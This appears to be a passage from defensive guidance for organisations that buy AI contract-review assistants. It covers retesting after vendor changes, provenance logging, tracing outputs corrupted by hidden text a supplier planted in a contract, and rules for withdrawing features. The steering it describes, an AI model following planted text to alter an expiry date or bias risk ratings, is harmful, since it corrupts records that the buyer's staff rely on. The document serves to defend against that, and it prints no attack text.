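A test result applies only to the combination of model, standing instructions, extraction software, search settings and display that was tested. If the vendor's new extraction software includes comments, suppliers gain a route to the model that none of the old tests covered. A new model may follow text that the old one ignored, and a change to the standing instructions that fixes one failure can cause another. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after such significant changes and using a smaller selection for scheduled reviews.

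The buyer may not notice that the model has changed. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of summaries that depart from their source, could report only general model names, because the original runs had not logged dated versions and the providers' names for the models did not refer to fixed versions. An assurance case with the same gap could not show that its test results apply to the model now in use.

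A short weekly test can reveal unannounced changes to the tool. Suppose the buyer runs 20 altered contracts through it every week. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, that week's test has an 88% chance of at least one failure. If it rises only to 3%, the chance is 46%. Even at the original 1%, about one week in six will produce a failure, so staff should repeat the failed case several times before they raise an alarm.

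The buyer also needs the vendor's cooperation, which it can write into the purchase contract. The vendor should agree to:

- give notice before it changes the model, extraction software, standing instructions or search settings
- supply an exact version identifier with every output
- keep the old version available while the buyer retests
- permit adversarial testing in a separate environment
- report known cases of steering even if it classifies them as content problems.

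The last duty matters because such cases may never appear in a public vulnerability record. A small buyer may not be able to negotiate the right to stay on an old version. It could instead agree with the vendor to stop automatic writing to its records whenever the vendor makes a change, and restart it after the tests.

### Provenance logs and machine-written fields

After an incident, the buyer will need to know which outputs the supplier's file could have affected. An ordinary audit trail records that an employee opened the assistant, but may not show what the model received. For each output, a provenance log should contain:

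- the user, the time and the exact request
- the versions of the model, standing instructions and extraction software
- every file version that supplied text, with its hash and uploader
- the extracted text as the model received it
- the output and every place where the system saved it
- any later edit or approval, with the name of the person responsible.

The extracted text takes up space, but without it an investigator may be unable to reproduce the output after the vendor updates the extraction software. The log will contain confidential contract terms, so it needs at least the same access restrictions as the contracts. It will also contain untrusted text from outsiders, which could steer an assistant that searches the log. Logs can also improve defences, as when Ahmed and colleagues use theirs in a regular audit that helps retrain their classifier on new attacks.

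Each field that a model fills in should carry a mark that identifies the model and the source file. When an employee checks an expiry date against the signed contract, the system should add the employee's name and the page they checked, and keep the original mark. A workflow can then require a confirmed date before it schedules a reminder or deletes a file. The mark has to survive exports and copies into other software, because without it someone reading a spreadsheet can't tell that a model filled in the date.

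### Correcting what came from a steered output

Suppose an employee finds the hidden line in the supplier's contract on 10 May. The log lists 14 outputs that used text from the contract, three of which the system saved: an expiry date, a summary and a register entry. Six more answers drew on the saved summary, and the system saved one of those as a briefing. Two answers then drew on the briefing. A search finds nothing based on those two, so the trace ends with 22 outputs, four of them saved.

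Staff should first remove the contract and the four saved outputs from search, keeping the original contract locked as evidence. If they correct the register but leave the summary searchable, the assistant may repeat the error the next day. They should next correct the values with the nearest deadlines, such as the expiry date that controls the renewal reminder. They can then replace the other saved outputs and notify the people who received the 18 unsaved answers.

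The log shows which outputs the model generated with text from the contract in its input, but not which of them the hidden line changed. To find out, staff can remove the line from a copy and rerun the same requests several times, which is in effect a paired test on a real file. They should also examine the supplier's other uploads and any decisions based on an affected output.

No log will record that an employee read "30 days" on the screen and typed it into an email. Searching mailboxes and registers for the supplier's name and the false value will find some of these copies. The buyer should plant a few such unlogged copies in the timed exercise and report in the assurance case how many the search misses.

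### When to withdraw a feature

The buyer should decide in advance which conditions would make it switch a feature off, because a team that depends on the tool will be tempted to explain away failures. Reasonable conditions include a confirmed case in which an outsider's text changed a material term, a retest result above the 2-point limit, an unannounced change by the vendor, and a gap in the provenance log.

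The buyer can withdraw some of the assistant's functions and keep others. If hidden text has altered an expiry date, the buyer can stop the assistant from writing to any date field but keep the on-screen summaries, with a warning to read the listed clauses. If a paired test shows that planted text biases risk ratings, the buyer can remove the ratings and keep the extracted terms. Someone outside the purchasing team should have the authority to make this decision without waiting for proof that the supplier acted deliberately, since the records need protection whether or not it did.

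The feature should return only after the vendor or buyer has fixed the fault and the full set of paired tests has passed, including new cases based on the incident. Until then, staff have to read the clauses themselves. A buyer that has used the assistant for years may have few people left who can do that quickly, so its staff should practise working without the assistant before an incident occurs.
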